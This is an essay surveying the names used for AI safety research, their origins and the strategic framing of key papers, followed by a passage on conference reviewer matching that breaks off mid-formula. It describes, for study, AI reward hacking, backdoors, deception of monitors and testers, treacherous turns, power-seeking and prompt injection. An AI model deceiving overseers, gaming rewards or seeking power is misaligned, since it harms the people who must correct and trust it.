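# Names for AI safety research in machine learning academia: ML safety, alignment, trustworthy ML, responsible AI and AI security

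## The five names and what each was meant to cover

Researchers who try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm have never settled on one name for their work. Five names are common in machine learning (ML), the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules: "ML safety", "alignment", "trustworthy ML", "responsible AI" and "AI security". Each is an umbrella label that groups several research problems as one field. The labels overlap considerably, and a paper on how to fool an image classifier could fit under at least three of them. But they came from different communities, which had different harms in mind.

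### Why a field needs a name

A line of work has academic recognition when peer-reviewed conferences and journals publish it, reviewers treat it as a proper subject, public funders pay for it and universities hire people to do it. All of this is hard to arrange for work that has no name, because a funder has to describe what it will pay for and a department has to tell applicants what sort of researcher it wants.

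A name also marks the boundary of a field. Drawing on the sociology of science, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a discipline's boundary affects what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge research, and whom the public treats as an expert. They add that these effects grow once journals, funders and departments have organised themselves along that boundary.

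Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, describe how an umbrella term becomes established. It starts as a fragile proposal that several areas of research belong together because they all bear on some public concern. Scientists use the term to build coalitions with officials, then organisations and programmes adopt it, and eventually laboratories and funding schemes hold the areas together. A field that won funding by promising to be useful then comes under pressure to deliver. Of their two cases, "nanotechnology" became an established field under that name, while "sustainability research" did so only in part because it competed with rival labels such as "earth system science" and "global change research". The AI research covered by these five names looks more like the sustainability case.

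Convert and Heilbron (2007), in *Where did the new economic sociology come from?*, trace the field to the later 1980s, when academic entrepreneurs gathered rather different researchers under an old label. The group was held together mostly by a shared wish not to be confused with certain neighbouring fields. *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements*, a study of strategic management by Hambrick and Chen, divides the formation of a field into differentiation from existing fields, mobilisation of people and the building of legitimacy. Differentiation and legitimacy plausibly conflict, because a new field has to claim a subject no other field has while resembling its neighbours enough for them to accept it. Both studies concern fields that succeeded, so they don't show how many well-named fields failed.

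### "AI safety" and "AI ethics"

Two older terms, "AI safety" and "existential safety", are the background to these five names. "AI safety" is the general term. It grew out of concern about existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace this concern from the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Little of this work was machine learning; its tools came from philosophy and decision theory. David Krueger, an ML researcher and long-standing member of the existential safety community, recalls in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. Krueger thinks they did so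 to make the subject respectable by including more ordinary problems, such as self-driving car crashes.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the term its technical content. They wrote about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot may knock over a vase because its objective covers only the mess (negative side effects). It may disable its vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It cannot ask a human about every object before throwing it away (scalable oversight). It should not learn by experiment what a wet mop does to an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and what it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift). Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security and fairness, but treated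 accidents as a separate class of problem.

The term "AI safety" did not stay that narrow. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, called it a "fuzzy catch-all" when it tried to map the literature, and limited its search to work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working under unusual inputs or inputs chosen by an attacker. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. In reward learning, a system learns its objective instead of being given one. Sam Bowman, in a 2022 guide for newcomers, described "AI safety" as the most common name for work on existential risk from AI, but an extremely vague one.

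Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the widest definition of AI safety, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They expect that many safety researchers would agree with it if asked, but argue that in practice the field often treats bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal.

Those topics belong mainly to "AI ethics", the usual name for the community that researches fairness (whether automated systems treat groups unequally), accountability and transparency. Many people call it the FAccT community, after those three subjects. Bowman describes its project as minimising the harms of present and near-future AI and spreading the benefits broadly. Outside computer science, "AI ethics" is used more loosely. *Responsible AI* (2024), a bibliometric study, applies it to a conversation that also includes industry, government and the public.

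### ML safety

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and two colleagues, working at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, defined "ML safety" as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks. Long-tail risks are events too rare to appear often in the training data. The paper also provided the field's problem list and divided the field into four groups.

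Robustness covers systems that have to withstand extreme events and attackers. The paper's example of an extreme event is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to one another and destroyed a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Its criticism of existing work on attackers is that most of it studied a simplified problem, in which the attacker may add a disturbance δ to an input x only if the disturbance's size stays under a small bound, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Real attackers don't have to stay within such a bound. For example, someone hiding malware needs the detector to miss the file, but doesn't need the file to look almost identical to a harmless one.

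Monitoring covers ways of noticing that something is wrong. It includes detecting anomalous inputs and misuse. It also includes calibration, which means that if a model gives a 70% chance of rain on a set of days, it should rain on 70% of them. Other goals are making models honest, so that their statements match what they represent as true, and finding hidden functions. A hidden function may be a backdoor, as when an attacker secretly trains a face-recognition lock to open for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery, or an ability the developers never knew the model had.

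Alignment, the third group, concerns objectives. Human values are hard to write down and optimise, and measurable proxies for them become unreliable when a system optimises them strongly. In one boat-racing game, a learning agent got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Alignment in this scheme also includes work on building agents that act cautiously when they are unsure what people want, and research into which values are worth having.

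Systemic safety covers the setting in which a model operates. Examples include ML tools that patch insecure code or detect cyberattacks, and forecasting tools that might help institutions make better decisions about powerful systems.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares this list with the 2016 one and identifies monitoring and systemic effects as the additions. The list also adds attackers, since Amodei and colleagues had left security aside. Fairness still has no group of its own and appears only among the values a system might learn. Hendrycks explained in a later co-written post that the paper was meant for academics and so left out a full discussion of existential risk.

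### Alignment

Alignment is the problem of making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. Hendrycks and colleagues treated it as one of four areas of ML safety, but other people have used the word for the whole field.

In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor traces the word "alignment" to a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which used the phrase "the value alignment problem". Russell soon moved on to other phrases, but Yudkowsky adopted the word in 2015. The researcher Paul Christiano used it in 2016, though he still preferred "AI control" for the problem of systems that competently pursue the wrong thing. A newsletter and an online forum took the name in 2018. The contributor also found "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, which hardly anyone had cited,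 and concluded that nearly all present use descends at least partly from Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That conclusion is more of a guess than the dates, which are easy to check.

At first, most ML researchers saw little use for the idea of alignment. Krueger argues in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that this changed with GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French if a user first typed a list of other fruits with their translations, but it did not follow instructions, because it had been trained only to continue text. Alignment techniques got the model to use its existing abilities to help users, which turned it into a product. After that, many researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want.

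This is looser than the original sense. A model can fail a user because it does not know how to do the task, which has nothing to do with its goals. It is also unclear whose goals count. Krueger separates intent alignment, where a system behaves as intended, from value alignment, where it acts on someone's values without waiting for orders. A translation app needs only intent alignment, while an agent that runs a person's affairs might need both. Burden and colleagues define alignment in terms of values, which may be those of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

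The problems under the label include learning human goals, stopping systems from gaming a proxy for those goals, and supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. One proposal for supervising such systems is debate, in which a second AI system challenges the first one's answer and a human judges whether the answer holds up.

The social meaning of "alignment" has also changed. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger described "alignment" as more specific to existential risk than "AI safety". A few years later, a researcher told Krueger that they did "just" alignment and none of the "crazy safety stuff".

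### Trustworthy ML

"Trustworthy ML" comes from computer security and software engineering, not from work on existential risk. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) traces its history. A 1999 National Academies report, *Trust in Cyberspace*, laid the foundations of "trustworthy computing". The US National Science Foundation ran a series of research programmes on trust from 2001, and in January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing". After two decades, "trustworthy" covered reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability.

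For AI, Wing adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability and ethical use of data and results, and leaves the list open. Later lists vary. *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices* (2021) includes reproducibility and generalisation. The *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023), from the security research community, lists fairness, robustness, interpretability and privacy. Those four are a reasonable core, and trustworthy ML can be defined as the study of the properties, beyond accuracy, that a model needs before people can reasonably rely on it.

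Grouping these properties has a technical rationale, which is clearest in Wing's discussion of formal verification, the practice of proving that a program behaves correctly. The classical task is to show that a program M has a property P, written M ⊨ P. A learned model depends on data, so Wing would also state the assumptions about the data D and prove D, M ⊨ P. P can be robustness, privacy or fairness, so researchers with quite different concerns can share methods. They can also study trade-offs between properties, such as how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer.

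Wing acknowledges that the scheme is limited because transparency and ethics may never have a formal definition, and some formal definitions of fairness contradict one another.

### Responsible AI

The phrase "responsible AI" took hold in companies, where it describes an organisation's conduct. Microsoft began drafting principles for AI in 2016 and published six in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft says it set up an internal committee on the subject in 2017 and later an Office of Responsible AI. Consultancies took up the phrase too. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) lists "Accenture, Responsible AI" as an affiliation of one co-author.

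Responsible AI has a second root in science policy. "Responsible research and innovation" is the idea that researchers and firms should think about the social effects of a technology while they design it, and give the people affected a say. BRAID's *Responsible AI Ecosystem*, a landscape study, begins its history of responsibility in computing earlier, in the 1950s.

Responsible AI is the practice of developing and using AI so that identifiable people and organisations answer for its effects. It covers bias, explanation, privacy and safety, as well as internal procedures for handling them. Written definitions barely distinguish it from trustworthy AI. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* treats "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI" as alternative terms for its subject. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a structured literature review, found that authors used the three terms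 interchangeably, and most of the terms it gathered to define responsible AI came from definitions of trustworthy AI. The remaining difference is that a model can be trustworthy, whereas responsibility belongs to whoever builds and deploys it.

### AI security

AI security is the defence of AI systems against deliberate attacks. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, describe it in the traditional terms of computer security, as maintaining a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability in the presence of an adversary. The analysis starts from an asset (a model's weights, say), someone who wants to steal or misuse it, and a weakness that lets them. The problems include poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a trained model err, theft of the model, recovery of private records from it, and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into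 the text a language model reads.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents AI security as a related field that adapts the concerns of AI safety to present-day systems. This seems doubtful as history, because the attack papers that Lin and colleagues cite include one from 2012 on data poisoning and one from 2014 on deceptive inputs, both earlier than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The first people to use AI security's methods already worked on attacks and defences.

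Lin and colleagues explain the difference between security and safety with a message sent over a noisy line. If Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, Bob can detect accidental damage. But an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues want separate terms because protection against accidents can be useless against an attacker. Other researchers count attacks as part of safety, and the boundary is still disputed.

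### One study under five names

Suppose a hypothetical research group wants to know how often people can get a chatbot to give harmful medical advice. The group writes 1,000 questions and asks each one twice, first as a worried patient would phrase it and then as someone trying to get around the safeguards would. Doctors review the answers and find 20 dangerous ones with the first phrasing and 300 with the second. All five labels fit this study, but the group would include different things in the abstract depending on which label it used.

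Framed as ML safety, the study would report both figures and examine the 20 closely. These may involve rare conditions or unusual drug combinations, the long tail of cases that come up every day when a chatbot has millions of users. The study would also test whether a monitor can catch the bad answers before a patient reads them, and whether the chatbot sounds less confident when it is wrong.

An alignment researcher would want to know why the 20 went wrong, and might test the chatbot on the same facts with exam questions. If it now gets 15 right, then in those cases it had the right information but gave the patient a different answer, possibly because its training rewarded answers that people liked. The other five look like ignorance and would matter less to this researcher. The researcher would also suspect from the 300 that the chatbot had learned to refuse certain wordings without learning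 to avoid the harm.

Researchers in "trustworthy ML" would report the rate of harmful advice in a table alongside accuracy, privacy and fairness. They might discover that most of the 20 answers went to patients who wrote in imperfect English. They would also check how many useful answers a more cautious version of the chatbot would withhold.

A paper on responsible AI would focus less on the chatbot than on the company that offers it. It would examine who tested the chatbot and approved its release, what patients were told, and who is accountable when someone is harmed. It would use the two figures as evidence about whether those procedures work.

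In an AI security paper, the 300 are the result. The paper has to describe the attacker, their access and the number of attempts they need. It might also cover an attacker who hides instructions on a web page that the chatbot consults, so that an innocent patient receives the bad advice. The study leaves out the 20. Lin and colleagues use nearly the same case, wrong medical advice caused by gaps in the training data, as their example of a safety failure with no attacker.

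| Name | First community | What it covers | Foreground in the chatbot study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML safety | ML researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI (2021) | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | Rare failures and whether a monitor catches them |
| Alignment | Existential safety researchers (from 2014) | Making a system pursue what its designers or users intend | Why the chatbot gave bad advice when it knew better |
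| Trustworthy ML | Trustworthy computing and computer security | Fairness, privacy, robustness and interpretability together | Harm rate beside other properties, and the trade-offs |
| Responsible AI | Companies and innovation policy | Conduct of those who build and deploy AI | Who approved the chatbot and who answers for it |
| AI security | Computer security researchers | Defence of AI systems against deliberate attack | How an attacker defeats the safeguards, and at what cost |

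## Why safety researchers broadened the name, and what it cost

In the summer of 2016 the White House held four symposia on AI. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, recalls that researchers often insisted that the talks keep to short-term problems. The ML researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about the long term to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But when the speakers described their own research, they talked about control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought would also matter for more advanced systems.

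People who worried about human extinction could make use of that overlap. Krueger, writing in 2026, gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example of how they used the name "AI safety" to make their subject respectable. The strategy was to put existential concerns beside problems that ML already accepted, state them in ML's vocabulary, leave the most contested motive out of the paper, and gain contributors. The evidence for this strategy comes mostly from participants, and nearly all of them had a stake because they were recruiting, promoting a research programme, or expressing regret about one.

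### A cleaning robot in place of a superintelligence

In Wiblin's interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), Amodei, the paper's co-lead author, complained that the safety community discussed utility functions and incentives too abstractly for anyone to act on what it wrote. He also complained that ML researchers largely took "AI safety" to mean a fear that machines would malevolently attack their creators, or worried that people who used the phrase would feed that fear. He thought it possible to study unsafe systems without constantly mentioning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas.

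*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists five problems, some of which ML researchers had studied for years. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature. Reward hacking and negative side effects, which are closer to the scenarios in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, had much less. Amodei and colleagues sorted the five by what goes wrong: the objective is mistaken, the objective is correct but impractical to check often, or the system learns badly from poor data. This classification makes problems from the literature on human extinction look like ordinary engineering faults.

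The change of vocabulary also affected how researchers framed the problems. "Wireheading" was an older term for an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal. Amodei and colleagues treated it as one case of reward hacking, which also includes a robot that hides the mess it should clean up. To stop a robot from damaging its surroundings as a side effect of its task, a designer could subtract a penalty d(sᵢ, s₀) from its reward, where d measures the distance between the present state of the world, sᵢ, and the initial state, s₀. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this robot would resist all change, including changes made by other people. A better penalty compares the results of the robot's actions with what would have happened had it done nothing. But doing nothing is not always safe, because a robot carrying a heavy box can do damage by suddenly stopping.

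"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered penalising an agent's influence, measured by a quantity from information theory called empowerment. This is the largest amount of information that the agent's possible actions could carry about the future state of its surroundings. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and an agent with a key has more. But an agent whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses has just two options, so its empowerment is one bit and the penalty would be very small. Making a vague worry about powerful machines this precise made the flaw in the proposed solution easy to see.

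Amodei and colleagues gave existential risk little attention. They mentioned superintelligence mainly to say that a productive discussion of accidents did not need such extreme scenarios, which tended to invite imprecise speculation. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the other lead author, Chris Olah (2016), similarly described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and the five problems as minor for now but important for future systems.

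Amodei discussed this openly, telling Wiblin that the "explicit strategy" was to link short-term problems to long-term ones. For distributional shift, the short-term example was a Google photo system, trained mostly on pictures of white people, that had labelled black people as gorillas. The long-term example was an AGI trained in a simulation and then released into the real world.

In Krueger's version, the ordinary problems made the extraordinary one respectable, whereas Amodei regarded the near-term and long-term versions as the same problem. Amodei's interest began with speech recognisers that did very well on American accents and terribly on others, and Amodei said it would be fine if the work turned out to be useful only as ordinary ML. Amodei was speaking within about a year of the paper, while Krueger, who did not co-write it, was looking back over a decade. But Amodei was also hiring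 for a safety team at the time and had good reason to make the subject sound sensible. The two accounts could both be true, since six people wrote the paper and may have had different motives.

### The motive that stayed out of the paper

The evidence is firmer for *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, because Hendrycks, its lead author, wrote about the same problems twice. The 2021 paper argues for safety research by citing the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX and the Chernobyl meltdown. In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author published *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts for readers already concerned about existential risk. In one post they wrote that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. They then went through many of the same problems again, this time with existential risk as the stated motive.

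The paper, for example, says people need honest models so that they know when to trust them. The post says honesty also guards against a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system hides its plans until humans can no longer stop it. The paper mentions power-seeking only in part of a sentence in its alignment section, while the post covers it first and warns that misaligned, power-seeking models could permanently disempower humanity.

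The paper still discussed deceptive AI, but in terms a reviewer could accept without having an opinion on human extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues cited Volkswagen, which built cars that evaded emissions monitoring, and simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when they detected a monitor. They then suggested that advanced systems might deceive people without malice, simply because deception won approval.

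The post also calls one version of honesty research "a very easy sell" to ML researchers. It lists several objections to work on moral decision-making, including that linking "alignment" with ethics will intimidate technical people, so safety researchers should talk about "task preferences" instead. Hendrycks and his co-author did not necessarily agree, but the choice of words was clearly under discussion. The post may also have been tailored to its own readers, who would have wanted to hear that existential risk had been the point all along.

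### Whether it brought people in

The early signs were good. Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic about long-term AI risk, said of the 2016 paper that the right people were asking the right questions. Amodei told Conn that both newcomers and established ML researchers had been in touch about working on its topics. Holden Karnofsky (2016) of the funder Open Philanthropy, who described four of the paper's authors as friends and technical advisers, recommended it as a guide to the research the organisation most wanted to support. Even Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, was moving in this direction. Its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, based on a 2016 talk, presents an agenda called "Alignment for Advanced ML Systems", which assumes that future AGI may share many qualities with present-day ML.

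But a warm reception is weak evidence that the framing caused the field to grow. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, in Tech Policy Press, summarises a review of peer-reviewed AI safety papers published up to November 2023. The review found that annual output had risen steadily since 2016. It links the rise to the spread of ML into critical uses, which would have led to work on reliability whatever the field was called.

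Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, showed introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers who had published at leading ML conferences in 2021. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of both *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved Problems*. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, popular among people already worried about AI risk, came last. Respondents commonly disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk, and asked for empirical evidence.

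This looks like support for leaving out the motive, but people who commented on the results saw a difficulty. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. Perhaps ML researchers simply prefer safety writing that omits the part they dispute, in which case a high rating says little about whether anyone changed their mind. One result also points the other way. A talk by Gates that was about alignment and existential risk from start to finish came in the second group, level with an article by Sam Bowman. (Respondents could tell that Gates was running the survey, though Gates doubted that this made much difference.)

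In the comments, one person suggested introducing uncontroversial ideas first and letting researchers work out the implications themselves. Another found this alarming and objected that safety advocates should choose arguments because they are true, not because they persuade. The first commenter answered that the suggestion didn't involve saying anything false. That defence seems right, and it applies to the two papers as well, but it doesn't address the risk that people who join a field for its uncontroversial part may never take an interest in the rest.

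### What the broad name let in

Amodei saw colleagues react differently early on when the safety team at OpenAI published technical work. Some said they now understood what safety research was, while others said it was just machine learning and they couldn't see the connection to AGI. Catherine Olsson, a research engineer, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI safety was not one field and was, if anything, a community of people who liked to use the phrase.

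Krueger saw the result while serving as one of the founding research directors of the British government's AI safety institute. The other, Yarin Gal, was happy to be called an AI safety researcher but not an AI *existential* safety researcher. Krueger counts this as a partial success, since the broad term had become respectable. But people could no longer tell from it whether a researcher worked on extinction risk, and Krueger says that people popularised "existential safety" to counter this dilution.

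Critch and Krueger (2020) used the narrower term "existential safety" in the title of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They suggested that researchers could always describe relevant work through smaller, more concrete problems, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had, and that the subject's association with science fiction put academics off. They did not object to describing the work through smaller problems, and called the overlap with present-day problems "a feature, not a bug". But they wanted researchers to ask whether each technique would still work on far more capable systems. A method that makes today's cars safer might still work on such systems, but if it doesn't, it could create a false sense of security.

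Critch and Krueger's narrower name, "existential safety," covers some of AI ethics but only part of AI safety. They observed that fairness and accountability often fall outside "safety" because these issues don't usually involve physical harm. But if AI systems came to have great influence over the world, failures in how people govern them could threaten human survival.

Distributional shift shows how far the label "AI safety" had separated from existential safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed it as one of five problems. Four years later, Critch argued in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) that progress on robustness to unfamiliar inputs would mostly help companies deploy AI sooner. On this view, companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better robustness research brings the release date forward and may leave the system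 no safer at release. The argument depends on Critch's belief that reliability is the main factor in decisions to deploy. If companies instead release systems on a schedule set by their competitors, robustness research would make those systems safer.

It is hard to measure how much the field was diluted. The review in Tech Policy Press found that only a very small fraction of AI safety papers dealt explicitly with extinction risk. This could mean either that other work had crowded out the founders' concern, or that the strategy had worked and hundreds of researchers who worried about extinction were leaving that worry out of their papers.

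Not everyone regards dilution as a loss. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions between kinds of harm. On that view, it was a mistake to think any group owned the name, and someone who joined to make cars safer belongs in AI safety as much as anyone else.

### How "alignment" broadened in turn

"Alignment" had been the more specific name. It broadened through commercial success, by way of a method that began as safety research.

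In 2017 Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on goals that nobody can write down. Amodei's example was holding a good conversation. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what people prefer, and the system then trains to score well with that model. Amodei presented this as progress on reward hacking and scalable oversight, two of the five concrete problems. Developers later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions. Krueger recalls that problems existential safety researchers had been obsessing over for years went from being seen as nonsense to being central "almost overnight". This is one participant's impression, but companies now had a commercial reason to care about these problems.

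Once "alignment" was widely used, it could mean several things, which *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* separates. If a bank announced that its new AI agent was "aligned", for example, the bank might mean only intent alignment. If the agent will move customers' money without waiting for orders, it also needs value alignment, and Krueger considers it an open question how close to perfect that alignment would have to be.

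The bank also needs to know whether the model is aligned. Krueger calls this the assurance problem and thinks it could be much harder than alignment itself. Developers train a model by trial and error instead of programming its goals line by line, so it is difficult to tell afterwards what goals it has learned. Krueger says that when a company calls a model aligned, it really means that the model seems aligned to the company.

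The bank's announcement also treats alignment as all or nothing. Every existing model misbehaves sometimes, so it is more useful to ask how aligned the agent is and whether that is enough for the job. Even if this agent is aligned enough, its successor might not be, because a more capable system could be better at fooling its testers, and AI companies plan to have AI systems design later ones. An agent might also be perfectly aligned with the bank and still be bad for the bank's customers. Krueger worries more broadly that AI systems could end up serving institutions that care about profit and not about people, or could help a small group seize power.

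Krueger argues that all of these confusions make the situation look better than it is. His argument is especially persuasive for assurance, because "alignment" now covers both "the model follows instructions" and "we have good evidence about what the model wants", which are very different claims. But the term was already ambiguous when ML researchers adopted it. Krueger acknowledges that even before "alignment" went mainstream, people used it for the technical problem, the goal of preventing catastrophe, any technical work towards that goal, and the community that did the work.

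### Whether the translation was a mistake

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a more basic objection in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*. He argues that the alignment community should have paid less attention to ML's ontology, the set of basic concepts the field uses to describe its subject.

In the older ML ontology, researchers gave an agent a goal by writing a reward function. Telling an AI system what to do in ordinary language made no sense in those terms. Nor did the ontology include "situational awareness", a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as the fact that it is being trained. Language models then turned out to take instructions in ordinary language, and ML researchers added both ideas without, in Ngo's view, working out how they fitted with the rest of the ontology. Ngo concludes that the alignment concepts were adopted because they described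 the new systems better, and that years of translating them had been slow and unrewarding.

Translating an idea into ML terms could also distort it. Ngo's example is "goal misgeneralisation". An agent might learn to collect a coin in a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. If a designer then moves the coin and the agent still runs to the right, an ML researcher would naturally say that it generalised incorrectly. But "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training equally well, so nothing in the training made either one the correct lesson. For Ngo, the real difficulty is that "correct generalisation" has no clear definition, and the ML term hides this by implying that it does.

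Ngo wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* largely to make alignment ideas understandable to ML researchers, and counts it among the efforts that now look less valuable. Ngo also blames Open Philanthropy and others for pushing hard for this kind of engagement. OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalisation, another such effort, studied whether a weaker supervisor could train a stronger model. Ngo thought it unpromising because it kept to ML's concepts. One person who replied to Ngo had understood this as a deliberate choice to let ML researchers contribute, and agreed that it hadn't worked out.

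Ngo's criticism is more credible because it covers Ngo's own work. But Ngo made it in hindsight and now prefers research done well away from the mainstream, and nobody can observe how alignment ideas would have developed in isolation. Ngo also concedes that ML researchers are good at pushing alignment researchers to be more precise and to build on existing literature. Ngo is unsure about the translation of one idea, "out-of-context reasoning", into ML terms, because it seems to have helped Owain Evans and others do interesting experiments.

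That concession is close to Amodei's original case for engagement. Amodei distrusted long chains of untested reasoning and wanted problems where an experiment could show that a researcher was wrong. The empowerment penalty is a small example, since its flaw appeared as soon as someone expressed the idea as a quantity. A reply to Ngo makes the related point that it isn't realistic to delay empirical work on deception until there is a scientific understanding of honesty.

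"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) is the hardest case for Ngo to explain. It describes an alignment problem in terms of reward functions, a concept Ngo considers inadequate, and its method later helped produce models that follow instructions. Ngo grants in a footnote that training models on instructions helped bring the two communities closer, partly by introducing the idea of a model's "persona", which belonged to neither community.

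## How a paper's declared subject area selects its reviewers

Researchers who submit a paper to a machine learning conference must choose a subject area from the conference's own list, whatever they call their field themselves. Machine learning research is published mainly at conferences. The largest general ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. AAAI covers all of AI, and EMNLP is one of several conferences on language processing linked to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). These conferences have grown too big for anyone to match papers with reviewers by hand, so software does most of the matching, and the declared subject area is one of its inputs. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people.

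*A Framework for Optimizing Paper Matching* (2012), an early study of how to automate the matching of papers to reviewers, states that reviewers' assessments determine a conference's programme and, "to some extent, the shape of a discipline". If so, whoever writes the list of subject areas has some influence on which disciplines take shape.

### From the submission form to the reviewers

*Near-Optimal Reviewer Splitting in Two-Phase Paper Reviewing and Conference Experiment Design* (2021) describes the usual arrangement. The organisers draw up a list of subject areas, authors tick the ones that fit their paper, and reviewers tick the ones they know. The area an author puts first is the paper's primary area. Authors usually also add keywords.

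Software then compares the text of each submission with each reviewer's own papers and gives every pair an affinity score, which estimates how well the reviewer's expertise fits the submission. At ICML 2026, these scores affected which submissions reviewers saw when they bid (marked the papers they were willing to review). ICML explained that people who joined late could see a list far outside their field because it had not yet computed their scores. It also told reviewers to keep their listed expertise up to date and include only relevant papers. A reviewer who had moved from image recognition to alignment could therefore remove their old image papers and would probably get fewer new ones to review.

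Each paper also has an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews and recommends whether to accept it. ICML's area chairs state their expertise and bid on abstracts, so the wording of an abstract can affect who makes that recommendation. In 2026 ICML aimed for four reviewers per paper and five or six papers per reviewer. The matching also had to follow ICML's *LLM Policy*, which let authors require reviewers who would not use large language models (LLMs).

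Area chairs then had four days to check the result. ICML advised them to sort the candidates by affinity score, and let them replace two reviewers per paper without special permission. An area chair can replace poorly matched reviewers, but will probably start from the same scores that were used to assign them.

### What the software maximises

Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences*, published a full account of the system they ran for AAAI 2021. ICML, AAAI and a third AI conference, IJCAI, adopted all or part of it in 2022. Let xᵢⱼ equal 1 if paper i goes to reviewer j, and 0 if it does not. Let sᵢⱼ, a number from 0 to 1, measure how good that match would be. The core of the problem is to choose every xᵢⱼ so as to

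maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to three conditions:

- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of reviewers that paper i should have (two in AAAI's first round)
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ cⱼ, where cⱼ is the most papers reviewer j may receive (three per round)
- xᵢⱼ = 0 if reviewer j has a conflict of interest with an author of paper i

Nearly every extra match raises the total, so papers normally get their full number of reviewers. Leyton-Brown and colleagues added small rewards and penalties to the total, such as a reward for choosing reviewers from different parts of the world and a penalty for choosing two co-authors to review the same paper. These additions hardly lowered the average match quality.

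The declared area enters through the match score:

sᵢⱼ = (¼Tᵢⱼ + ¼Aᵢⱼ + ½Kᵢⱼ) ^ bᵢⱼ

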